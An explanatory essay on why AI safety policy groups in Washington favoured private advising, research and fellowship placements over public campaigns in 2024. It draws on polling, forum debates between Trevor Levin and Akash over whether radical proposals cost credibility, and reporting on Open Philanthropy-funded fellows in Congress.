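# Why AI safety policy groups avoided public campaigns in 2024

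## What AI safety policy groups did in 2024 and how it differed from a public campaign

AI safety policy groups are organizations that seek government action to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Those risks range from AI helping someone make a biological weapon to AI causing the death of all or nearly all humans (extinction risk). Some of the groups do research or give advice, while others lobby or campaign. In 2024 most of them, especially those in Washington, tried to shape policy through private meetings, research and staff placed in government, and did not try to mobilize the public. People in the field call this low-profile strategy the inside game.

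A public campaign, or outside game, is an organized effort to make many people care about an issue and press politicians on it. In the inside game, an analyst might write a memo on which AI models need safety tests, take it to the committee aide who is drafting a bill, and count it a success if one paragraph makes it into the bill. A campaigner would rather the aide's boss got four hundred calls from constituents. The analyst depends on the trust of a few people, who may all have new jobs after the next election. A campaign still has its supporters after an election, but nobody closely controls what they end up asking for.

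### The peak of 2023 and the decline after it

The groups avoided public campaigns soon after a year of unusually public warnings about AI. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google so that he could warn about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

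Governments reacted within months. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Britain held an AI safety summit in November and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. But the letter and the statement were appeals by prominent people, and neither created a membership that could press politicians afterwards.

Public worry then fell. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,989 adults that November, 43 percent chose one of the two highest answers. A year later the figure was 36 percent among 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication that reported YouGov's results. The samples differ in size, but chance alone would not normally produce a ten-point drop. Concern later rose again, from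 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025).

These polls measure concern, but a person can be concerned when a pollster calls without having thought about AI all year. Search data come closer to measuring attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The finding suits the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, because the foundation wants to mobilize the public around jobs, children and other everyday concerns. If the finding is right, though, the 2023 peak was mostly in news coverage and official interest, most people had never looked up the subject, and there was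 less public interest to lose than the headlines suggested.

By the spring of 2024, headlines had also turned against people warning about AI risk. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) appeared the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and described him as the firm's last influential leader known to question its push to deploy AI fast. According to the article, the consensus in Silicon Valley was now to release AI quickly and widely. This conclusion was about companies and had no direct bearing on what voters or Congress would accept.

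### Support without salience

In February 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland asked 3,610 registered voters about nine proposals for regulating AI. Very large majorities of both parties favored them, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. But majorities also found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that regulation would stifle innovation, so support might have weakened if somebody had paid to advertise against the proposals.

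Support is what people think of a policy when asked, while salience is how important they find the issue compared with others. AI had low salience. *Poll* (Axios, 2023) reports a survey of 2,203 US adults that the polling company Morning Consult ran that October. In the survey, 69 percent were concerned about the development of AI, and 78 percent wanted political advertisements to disclose how they used it. But regulating AI ranked 11th among the 15 priorities people rated, with 27 percent calling it a top priority and another 33 percent calling it important but lower. The priorities ranked above it included avoiding a government shutdown, cutting the deficit, health care and immigration.

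Even 27 percent overstates how much the issue was on people's minds, because a list reminds people of things they would not have brought up. Gallup (2024) asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list. In April 2024, 1 percent gave an answer that Gallup categorized as the advancement of computers and technology, which covers more than AI. From May to October, the share was below half a percent every month. In October, 21 percent named immigration and 21 percent named the economy in general.

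A member of Congress who read both kinds of poll would have concluded that voters supported AI regulation but that almost none of them would base their vote on it. Axios reached a similar conclusion and suggested that Congress might delay its decisions until after the 2024 election.

It is harder to say what a safety group should do about low salience, because it can support opposite plans. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public is not paying attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the outcome. They take this as a reason to raise public attention, since those elites include a well-funded technology lobby. A think tank in Washington could read the same research as a reason to spend its time with elites. That reading is sound as long as the officials in charge are willing to listen and the industry has not yet organized in opposition.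 Those conditions described Washington fairly well in 2023, but less well with each month that followed.

### Who did what

Most of the field's money and staff were in research institutes and fellowship programs. The research institutes included the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also works on technology policy well beyond AI safety. Their staff wrote reports, testified, briefed aides and commented on draft rules. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the best-known fellowship, which pays for technical experts to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. People doing this work hoped to shape documents such as the roadmap for AI legislation that four senators from both parties published in May 2024, and institutions such as Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

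Lobbying groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, asked legislators for particular laws. They were open about what they wanted, which can be mistaken for campaigning, but they worked mainly through legislators and their aides.

The protest groups were far smaller. PauseAI and its American sister organization, PauseAI US, demonstrated for a halt to development of the most advanced AI systems. Both barred members from doing anything illegal, while Stop AI practiced civil disobedience.

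Several organizations fit none of these descriptions well. The Future of Life Institute lobbied governments and also addressed the public, as it had with the pause letter. Encode Justice, a youth organization, lobbied with the support of its student members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize communication with the public and policymakers over technical research. ControlAI, in Britain, campaigned openly.

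In 2024, AI safety policy groups put most of their money and staff into work other than public campaigns, though there were exceptions. Two later accounts support this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from 2026, reports that over the preceding decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on efforts to make elite institutions take the risk seriously. That money supplied AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government with trained people. The newspaper calls the more recent videos for a mass audience a change of strategy, but the sums were still modest. The Future of Life Institute's program for funding such content, which began in 2025, planned to spend $100,000 a month. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, quotes a report by Social Change Lab, a group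 that studies protest movements, which called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Neither account breaks the spending down by year or type of organization, so the share for 2024 can't be calculated from them.

### What the law allows

Many of these groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the groups may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what they do. An outsider might suppose that these limits kept them quiet.

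"Substantial" is vague, so a charity can choose a numerical test instead. Its yearly lobbying limit is then 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission, plus smaller shares of anything above that, with a maximum limit of $1 million. It may use only a quarter of that limit for grassroots lobbying, which means appealing to the public to contact legislators about a specific bill. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on grassroots lobbying.

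The rules slightly favor lobbying legislators directly, since a dollar of allowance goes further in a senator's office than in a mailing to voters. But they don't restrict public education. A charity may make films about the dangers of AI, buy advertisements, hold public meetings and argue that the government should act, as long as it stays away from candidates and keeps its calls to action on particular bills within the allowance. Mothers Against Drunk Driving is a charity of this type and became a household name. An organization that wants to lobby more can set up a sister body under section 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund. Such a body has no such cap on lobbying but cannot offer donors the tax deduction. The law explains why the charities stayed out of the 2024 elections and may have led some to scale back their plans slightly, but it doesn't explain why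 so few of them tried to reach the public at all.

### The stated reasons and the record behind them

There were three arguments for working quietly. A public fight could set off partisan polarization, in which the two main parties and their voters come to hold opposed positions on an issue. Officials might stop taking a group seriously once it started talking about human extinction. And since few people in government understood the technology, expertise would give a group more influence than public attention could. The main objection is that an issue without a constituency, meaning people or organizations that will reward or punish politicians for what they do on it, has nobody to defend it when governments change.

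Few AI safety policy groups published their reasons for not campaigning publicly, as organizations seldom explain what they are not doing. Much of the record consists of arguments on internet forums, press reports and later accounts, often by critics of the strategy. For instance, Transformer's account of the worry about polarization relies partly on Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report. Rogers favors public involvement and was describing the views of people who do not. She called the worry a "slightly more reasonable" ground than the plain disdain for the public that she had also met. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against a mass movement in his own name, but he did so in September 2025, after the politics of AI had changed.

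Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, said on a podcast in 2024 that her group's protests were often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting." Her remark is useful evidence because she runs protests and had no quiet strategy to defend. If she was right, part of the silence came from the temperament of the people the field had recruited, and the strategic reasons may have come afterwards or only justified a habit they were already comfortable with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, offered a less kind explanation in the Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. No published evidence establishes how much either explanation mattered compared with the three official ones.

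Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year by a critic of the whole AI safety field, describes AI panic flooding public debate and then provoking a backlash. One of its examples is an "Action Plan" by the company Gladstone AI, which raised the possibility of jail for people who release dangerous models. Opponents can attack a public document like this as easily as they can attack a march, but publishing one does not mobilize supporters. A group could therefore draw public criticism for its proposals in 2024 without having a public following to respond.

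## The 2024 dispute over whether extinction talk and radical proposals cost credibility

The worry about credibility is easier to document than the other reasons for staying quiet, because people in the field argued about it in writing. In spring 2024 Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin on LessWrong, a forum popular in AI safety, wrote that parts of the AI safety policy community underrated how much a radical proposal can harm the people who make it and their allies. Two people with their own experience of Washington replied and disagreed on important points.

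In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Levin described himself as an AI governance program associate at Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, and said he helped allocate its resources. He had joined in June 2023 after helping to found a nonprofit that guides people into careers in AI risk, according to his Open Philanthropy staff biography, *Trevor Levin*. He posted in a personal capacity, not on the foundation's behalf. He put a very high value on influence in Washington. When people in the field rated a 5 percent improvement in US AI policy about as highly as 32.5 good explanatory videos, he objected that they were massively underrating the US government.

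### How a radical proposal could backfire

Levin criticized a popular use of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and commentators treat as open to serious discussion at a given time. Advocates may propose something well outside the window, hoping to shift it so that milder proposals sound reasonable. Levin granted that the concept allows for the opposite result, in which a wild proposal narrows the range. But he thought people who picture a window tend to forget this, because nobody trying to open a window closes it by accident.

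He expected the harm to arise because officials have too little time to examine every proposal on its merits. They look instead for quick signs, such as whether the people behind a proposal are credible and whether other serious people agree. If a proposal sounds unreasonable, officials may hold it against everyone on the same side. A think tank asking for a modest reporting rule could then get a colder reception because of what someone else wrote in a magazine.

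Levin, by contrast, described small measures as a ratchet, because each does some good, is hard to reverse, and leaves less to ask for next time. His example was the requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order that companies report on their most advanced models. A government office would have the job and legal authority to collect the reports, officials would gain experience in handling them, and it would come to seem natural for the government to have this information. Anyone who later wanted stricter rules could expand the office and its authority instead of creating them. Levin doubted that any of this would have happened if the field had worked only on its ideal policy.

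The example supports only part of the argument. Expanding an office is easier than founding one, but the duty came from an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A law would have been harder to repeal, though also much harder to pass. Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked readers for studies rather than more anecdotes.

### The TIME article and what people remembered of it

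The radical proposal that came up most in the dispute dated from March 2023. Soon after the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in TIME magazine that a pause was too little. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, in a passage the forum user jacquesthibs (2023) reposted on 29 March. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) called for governments to shut down every large cluster of the chips used to train AI, cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower that cap over time. Countries would agree to this by treaty, with no exceptions for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter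 by airstrike."

The next day a reporter raised the article at the White House. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a "comprehensive process" already under way. The reporter then quoted an expert's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed. She called it "pretty dramatic" and thanked him for the drama before taking the next question. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* (2023) names the reporter as Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky.

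This exchange is limited evidence. Doocy put the question as a joke, and Jean-Pierre laughed first at his delivery. She gave him much the same answer about extinction as about the letter, and added that the administration was taking the matter very seriously. Biden signed his executive order seven months later. Still, she gave a straight reply about the letter but laughed when asked about Yudkowsky's prediction, which is roughly the difference in treatment that Levin had in mind.

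People kept bringing up the airstrike passage after the laughter had ended. Levin wrote in 2024 that he regularly heard "bombing datacenters" used as an example of a clearly extreme idea. Sometimes the people who mentioned it seemed to find a less radical proposal more reasonable by comparison. At other times they took it as proof that the "doomers" wanted crazy things and deserved no hearing. Often they concluded that these people were socially clumsy and didn't understand politics. The article may therefore have helped moderates in some of the cases Levin described. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's most radical groups do to its moderate ones.

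Yudkowsky's proposal also became cruder as people repeated it. He had written of a treaty, with strikes as the last means of enforcing it. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, left out the treaty, and even a sympathetic commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later remembered a proposal to nuke data centers. Some of the harshness was in the original, though. When the forum discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader defended the article as a call for enforceable treaties, and another replied that it proposed attacking countries whether or not they had signed. An official who hears about the article third-hand will probably hear only a short, crude version and neither of these readings. Explaining a radical proposal well can't fully prevent this harm, because most people never see the explanation.

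Levin did not say how often he had heard the phrase or from whom. If most of the speakers already opposed regulation, they would have used another insult if Yudkowsky had not written the article. Levin's report is good evidence that people in policy circles still used the article against the field a year later, but it cannot establish that any official turned down a modest proposal because of it.

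### What officials said about their meetings

The longest reply came from Akash, who had held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff about AI risk in May and June of 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. He described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue with hath in which he appears as Orpheus. He had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm view. Many were grateful for someone who could explain what a large language model is, and some said they were already worried about AI like that in the *Terminator* films.

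The staffers were friendly, but Akash thought that perhaps only four of them both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help with legislation. Only about one office in ten wanted a leading role on AI. He warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell him if they now thought worse of AI safety. He had also rarely stressed loss of control over AI, listing it among other threats, and said he would emphasize it more next time. The meetings therefore tested how staffers responded to extinction risk when it was presented soberly alongside more familiar dangers. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* doubted that Congress was as open as Akash believed, because military planners in America and China both wanted the technology.

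In his reply to Levin, Akash also said he had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them about meetings or made meetings feel like a waste of time. None had named radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something wasn't possible, for instance because it needed a particular committee's approval, and then got upset at the delay. Akash concluded that advocates ruin their reputation by being ignorant or rude, explaining things poorly, or having no specific request. He advised them to think less about how radical an idea is and more about what a given listener might find useful. He said many policymakers were curious about the most speculative dangers.

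If Akash had spoken to a random sample of candid people, their answers could nearly rule out widespread dislike of radical ideas, but not strong dislike among a minority. If one official in ten would have named radical ideas, the chance of hearing the complaint from none of 20 people would be about 12 percent, and from none of 40 about 1.5 percent. The sample was not random, however, and the bigger problem is that he asked about meetings. Levin was mostly worried about officials who judge a proposal quickly and may never meet the people behind it, so they would have no meeting to complain about.

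Levin agreed that being radical and being uninformed are separate faults, but said that the more radical the request, the more competent its advocate has to be. Part of the reason is that radical requests involve more procedure. Amending the existing export control law is modest and fairly simple to carry out, while a new agency to license AI model training needs new powers, a budget and several committees. Someone who asks for the agency has many more chances to seem ignorant of how Washington works, which is what the policymakers Akash interviewed complained about. If Levin is right, the interviews fit his argument better than Akash supposed, though they would also mean that an advocate can avoid most of the damage by preparing well.

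They also disagreed about who benefits from calling ideas radical. Akash pointed out that industry has a strong incentive to make even ordinary regulation look extreme, so safety groups should be slow to accept the label. Levin thought an appeal to incentives could be made against any argument. He wrote that groups with radical programs have incentives too, because their funding depends on playing down dull practical obstacles, and that doing so was socially easier on LessWrong.

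### Warnings without demands

Akash and Levin came closest to agreement on past events. Akash thought the most influential attempts to widen the debate had been strongly positive. He named the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, writings by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the investor Ian Hogarth, and the TIME article. Levin thought most of these had been great but was unsure about the pause letter. He was surprised that Akash included the TIME article, because in it Yudkowsky demanded specific, drastic steps from particular actors, whereas Hinton and the signatories of the extinction statement had mainly described a danger.

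This distinction resolves much of the dispute over extinction talk. Levin never argued that groups should keep quiet about extinction. In his reply, he wanted some groups to pursue small measures while others kept making a clear case for the dangers. An organization that avoided the word "extinction" in 2024 for fear of losing credibility was more cautious than Levin's argument, the best-known one for caution, required. ControlAI later spoke explicitly to British lawmakers about extinction and won public backing from many of them.

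Akash also doubted that moderation had achieved much. He wrote that almost no group had achieved tangible wins, and that the few wins involved both moderates and hard-liners. Outside AI, he added, plenty of organizations seemed to gain influence by refusing to compromise. Levin offered the farm lobby as a counterexample, saying it makes friends with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies a year. He also thought Akash had overlooked the European Union's AI Act and Biden's order. He credited the first to a radical Future of Life Institute together with more moderate groups, and he wasn't sure which strategy deserved credit for the second. Levin noted that both sides could find supporting examples. With so few wins in AI safety, nobody could separate the effect of a group's tone from that of its timing or its allies.

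### Whether Congress still passes small measures

A commenter who claimed long experience in Washington criticized the strategy of accumulating small wins. This person wrote that Congress now passes fewer bills than at any time in the modern era, and that those it passes are large. Some transform a whole field, like the Affordable Care Act, the Trump tax cuts or the CHIPS Act for semiconductors. Others are bills that Congress has to pass, such as the periodic renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, and members attach many smaller proposals to them. The commenter could think of nobody effective in Washington who pursued small wins, and thought credibility and consensus mattered mainly to officials in the executive branch, if to anyone.

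This is better evidence than an impression from meetings, since anyone can check which bills became law. But a large bill can include a small request. For example, a group could get two paragraphs on AI reporting into an aviation bill. The major laws on the commenter's list also had the backing of a party or a president, which AI regulation lacked, and it ranked low among voters' priorities. The observation does weaken the idea of a steady series of small AI laws, each making the next one easier, because years may pass before another suitable bill comes along. It counts for less against Levin's main example, which came from the executive branch, where the commenter acknowledged that Levin might have a point.

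Levin posted the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone responded to his request for research. In anchoring experiments, people who first see a high number tend to give higher estimates, as shoppers do when a store prints an inflated list price beside the real one. A bold demand might similarly make a moderate one seem more reasonable. And if many people privately hold a view that they think is unacceptable, the first to voice it can set off a cascade of others doing the same. Levin answered that this was "all pretty compelling". Neither effect settles the matter, because an official, unlike a shopper who still wants the product, can stop taking calls from a group that seems unserious.

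### The credibility of quiet groups

Modest requests can also damage trust. One participant in the tlevin thread recommended that loud activists make outrageous demands while respectable people, funded by effective altruist donors, take jobs in congressional offices. These staffers would make small requests that would sabotage AI without appearing to. This was a single anonymous comment, and Levin had defended his own small measures openly. But the comment was on a public website, and it would be very useful to opponents who wanted to discredit the field.

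In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but was writing for himself, argued that the AI safety community seeks money, jobs and influence inside institutions to an unusual degree, and that outsiders distrust anyone who does this, whatever the motive. The backlash he listed included hostile press coverage with a conspiratorial slant and attacks on billionaire philanthropy. He recommended, among other things, doing more to inform the public, because outsiders are less likely to see this as a grab for power. If he is right, a group that stays quiet to avoid seeming crazy could still damage its reputation by seeming sly.

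Asking only for moderate measures can also raise a problem of honesty. In a discussion of *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a commenter considered activists who believe that the police deserve to lose their funding. If they asked only for moderate reforms, they would mislead people about their views. A researcher who believes that AI may kill everyone would likewise mislead a senator by asking only for better documentation. The request can be sincere as a first step, but the senator may reasonably feel deceived on learning from someone else what the researcher believes.

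### When two small wins beat one bold attempt

Akash suspected that people's choice of strategy depended on how bad they thought the situation was. Small wins would appeal to someone who expected voluntary standards to do a lot of good, but not to someone who thought far more was necessary. Levin replied that even a drastic policy might be easier to reach in stages, so pessimists faced the same choice of strategy. He agreed that if there was no time to build on small wins, it was better to "take a 2% shot" at the policy one really wanted. But even with only five years left, he preferred to get a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026, and be in a better position by 2029.

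An example with invented numbers, apart from Levin's 2 percent, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a bold attempt in 2024 has a 2 percent chance of winning the ideal policy at once. The gradual route begins with a small measure in 2024, which has a 50 percent chance of passing. If it passes, a second measure in 2026 has a 40 percent chance. If both pass, the ideal policy has a 15 percent chance in 2029. The gradual route then has a 3 percent chance of success (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.03), slightly higher than the bold attempt's.

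The two small measures pass together in 20 percent of cases, so the gradual route comes out ahead only if the ideal policy then has a better than 10 percent chance of passing. That is more than five times its chance at the start. Levin's ratchet is the claim that small wins make the ideal policy more likely, but the exchange contains no evidence on how large the effect is.

If dangerous AI arrives in 2027, the third step comes too late, so the gradual route cannot deliver the ideal policy and the option with a 2 percent chance is better. If nobody knows the date, the gradual route is still better as long as the chance of having until 2029 is above two thirds, because two thirds of 3 percent is 2 percent.

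So far the small measures have counted only as steps toward the ideal policy. If they also reduce the danger themselves, they can be the better choice even with the short deadline. If the ideal policy is worth 100 points and each small measure is worth 3, the bold attempt is worth 2 points on average, and the two small measures are worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.1. Because the bold attempt has only a 2 percent chance of success, each small measure needs to do only about 3 percent as much good as the ideal policy for the two approaches to be equal. Someone who believes the small measures do no good at all, as some of the most pessimistic people in the field do, will still choose the bold attempt.

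Different groups can also try the bold and gradual approaches at the same time. The credibility argument then depends on how much a failed bold attempt hurts the other groups. If they have until 2029 and only the ideal policy counts, the bold attempt would have to cut the gradual approach's chances by about two thirds to do more harm than good. Levin's stories about "bombing datacenters" make some damage plausible, but they don't come close to showing damage that large.

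### Crying wolf

A different fear about credibility had come up in 2023, in the weeks when the warnings were most successful. Some people who took extinction risk seriously thought the warnings might have succeeded too early. They expected dangerous AI to be more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. By 2028, they thought, people would have seen many benefits from AI and some of the everyday harms that its other critics had predicted, but nothing close to extinction. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on the exhaustion of the planet's resources, came to look to many of its readers. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and the people who had warned of extinction would have lost their credibility just as the real danger was beginning.

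Levin was concerned with how a proposal sounds when an official hears it, while the crying-wolf argument is about what people remember years later. That argument applies to sober warnings as much as to wild ones, including the extinction statement Levin admired, because a measured tone doesn't protect credibility if the predicted date turns out to be wrong.

The usual reply to the worry that warnings would later look foolish was that AI would keep improving. Even if it was 20 years from being dangerous, it would be doing impressive things in ten, and few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Those who had raised the worry agreed that this was a strong answer. Others were less sure, because people come to see a technology as harmless when they use it every day with good results, and its makers can then say that the alarmists nearly deprived everyone of it.

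Events since then fit the reply better. The fall in public concern that YouGov recorded after 2023 did not last. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, written about three years after the pause letter, Elmore claims that the idea of pausing AI is quickly gaining acceptance, though she heads PauseAI US and so has an interest in saying so. The argument could still prove right. Its proponents advised the field to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come and that it might well take more than a decade. The extinction statement gave no date, but Hinton had publicly spoken of five to 20 years, a range that begins in 2028.

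## Fellows and think tanks in Washington: expertise as a source of influence

To make use of their credibility with officials, groups needed something to offer them, and in Washington they mainly offered expertise. Open Philanthropy, where Levin worked, paid for much of it by funding think tanks that studied AI and fellowships for technical experts. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

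### How the placements worked

Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows, in 2022, had 15 members, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. One of those two, Max Katz, was an astrophysicist who had worked for the chip company Nvidia. He joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and helped with the Senate's AI caucus. Two years later, Heinrich was one of the four senators behind the roadmap for AI legislation.

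The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which opened at about the same time, ran a larger program of the same kind. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trained specialists, most of them in AI or biotechnology, and helped them find one- or two-year placements. The host got an extra expert without paying a salary, and Horizon says the host decided what the fellow worked on.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* has the fullest figures. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. Many then got permanent government jobs, so a donor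 who paid for one year of someone's work might influence policy for much longer.

Binghamton University's student notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the number of fellows and alumni at more than 100. That total spans several years and several technologies and includes fellows at think tanks, so only a small part of it can have been working on AI in Congress at any one time.

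### Free labor for people who already agree

Offices took the fellows because few of their own staff understood the technology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to advise donors, bases its case for the program on this gap between technical experts and the government.

The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) how such help can matter even if it changes nobody's mind. In their model, a legislator wants progress on several issues but is short of time, staff and knowledge. A lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and drafting for one of those issues. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but progress on that issue now takes less of the office's time and staff, so the office makes more of it. The model helps explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already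 agree with them. Older theories, which held that lobbyists buy votes or win legislators over with information, don't explain this very well.

Suppose a senator's staff spend 10 hours a week on AI and 50 on energy, and a donor funds a fellow who adds 40 hours, all for AI. AI then gets 50 hours if the staff keep their own schedule, or 40 if they move their 10 hours to energy. Work on AI rises by at least 30 hours, and at most a quarter of the donor's gift ends up helping energy. A senator who wants nothing done about AI has little reason to host the fellow, so lobbyists do best with allies, especially those who are short of staff.

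In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, gives another reason to prefer having fellows work for allies over trying to persuade officials. He cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. Voters are very different from chiefs of staff, but if he is even roughly right, a fellow who spends all week doing an ally's work is a better use of resources than a long list of introductory meetings.

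Free staff time can't turn a legislator into an ally, because it goes toward what the legislator already wants, which may only partly overlap with what the donor wants. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office was writing letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. People worried about AI catastrophe often support export controls, but so do national security hawks. Banks was already tough on China, so the fellow at most added technical detail to his position.

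### Why advisers keep their advice private

Segerie also estimated in 2026 that 70 percent of his organization's work is invisible to the public, mostly private memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker. When he started, he would deliver a prepared message at meetings regardless of what the official needed. He found it worked better to ask what the official was busy with that month, send a short note about it and perhaps introduce someone useful. Weeks or months later, the official might call with a question close to Segerie's real concern, and by then would trust his answer.

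This kind of trust depends on privacy. An official who asks an outsider for help is admitting ignorance, and will probably stop asking if the exchange appears in a newsletter. Mistakes do more damage in the executive branch, where, in Segerie's experience, perhaps three or four people matter and they all know one another, so one clumsy meeting can hurt an organization's standing with all of them.

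His experience is in Paris and with international bodies, and he says he has none in the United States. He also could not tell how much people like him influenced what governments did. A critic who works in the same French circles doubted that his group had caused the successes he partly credited to it. The critic added that nobody who wasn't present can criticize private advice, so bad advice may go uncorrected.

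Groups that give advice privately may also hide the beliefs behind it. Segerie found that almost all the think tanks whose members talk to him freely about catastrophic risks obscure those risks in public. His own group removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. About ten civil society organizations also wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared officials would dismiss the whole letter if it mentioned a risk those officials didn't believe in. Segerie's group refused to sign and sent its own submission.

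Segerie runs an advocacy organization and, as he acknowledges, wants donors to fund more of that work. His observations still show a weakness in quiet advice. He calls a recommendation brittle if officials adopt it without knowing the reason for it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. An adviser who always starts from the official's own agenda may never explain that reason.

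### How a low profile became a charge of hidden influence

In October 2023 a Politico investigation found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was leading the chamber's work on AI, and his three main partners, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had plans for licensing AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

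Critics told Politico that the network would steer Congress toward distant dangers and away from rules restricting AI companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest because the funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. This concern was plausible, since Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI.

Politico continued its reporting on the network in December, describing the role that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, had played in President Biden's executive order. The Washington Examiner later quoted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, telling an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action." Early in 2024, Politico reported on two nonprofits that had started lobbying Congress directly. According to a short notice by Schonauer (2024) in *Trending*, many critics saw the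 nonprofits' warnings as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied openly, but this did not prevent suspicion of the donors.

Open Philanthropy had published the names, backgrounds and hosts of its first fellows, including Katz's job with Heinrich, so Lazzaro's charge that it was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" was, strictly speaking, unfair. But a voter in New Mexico had no reason to check a foundation's website to find out who was advising the senator. Fellows also don't register as lobbyists, whereas a company's lobbyists must register and report what they lobby about. Because the network had made so little effort to explain itself to the public, many people first heard of it from a reporter who had uncovered it.

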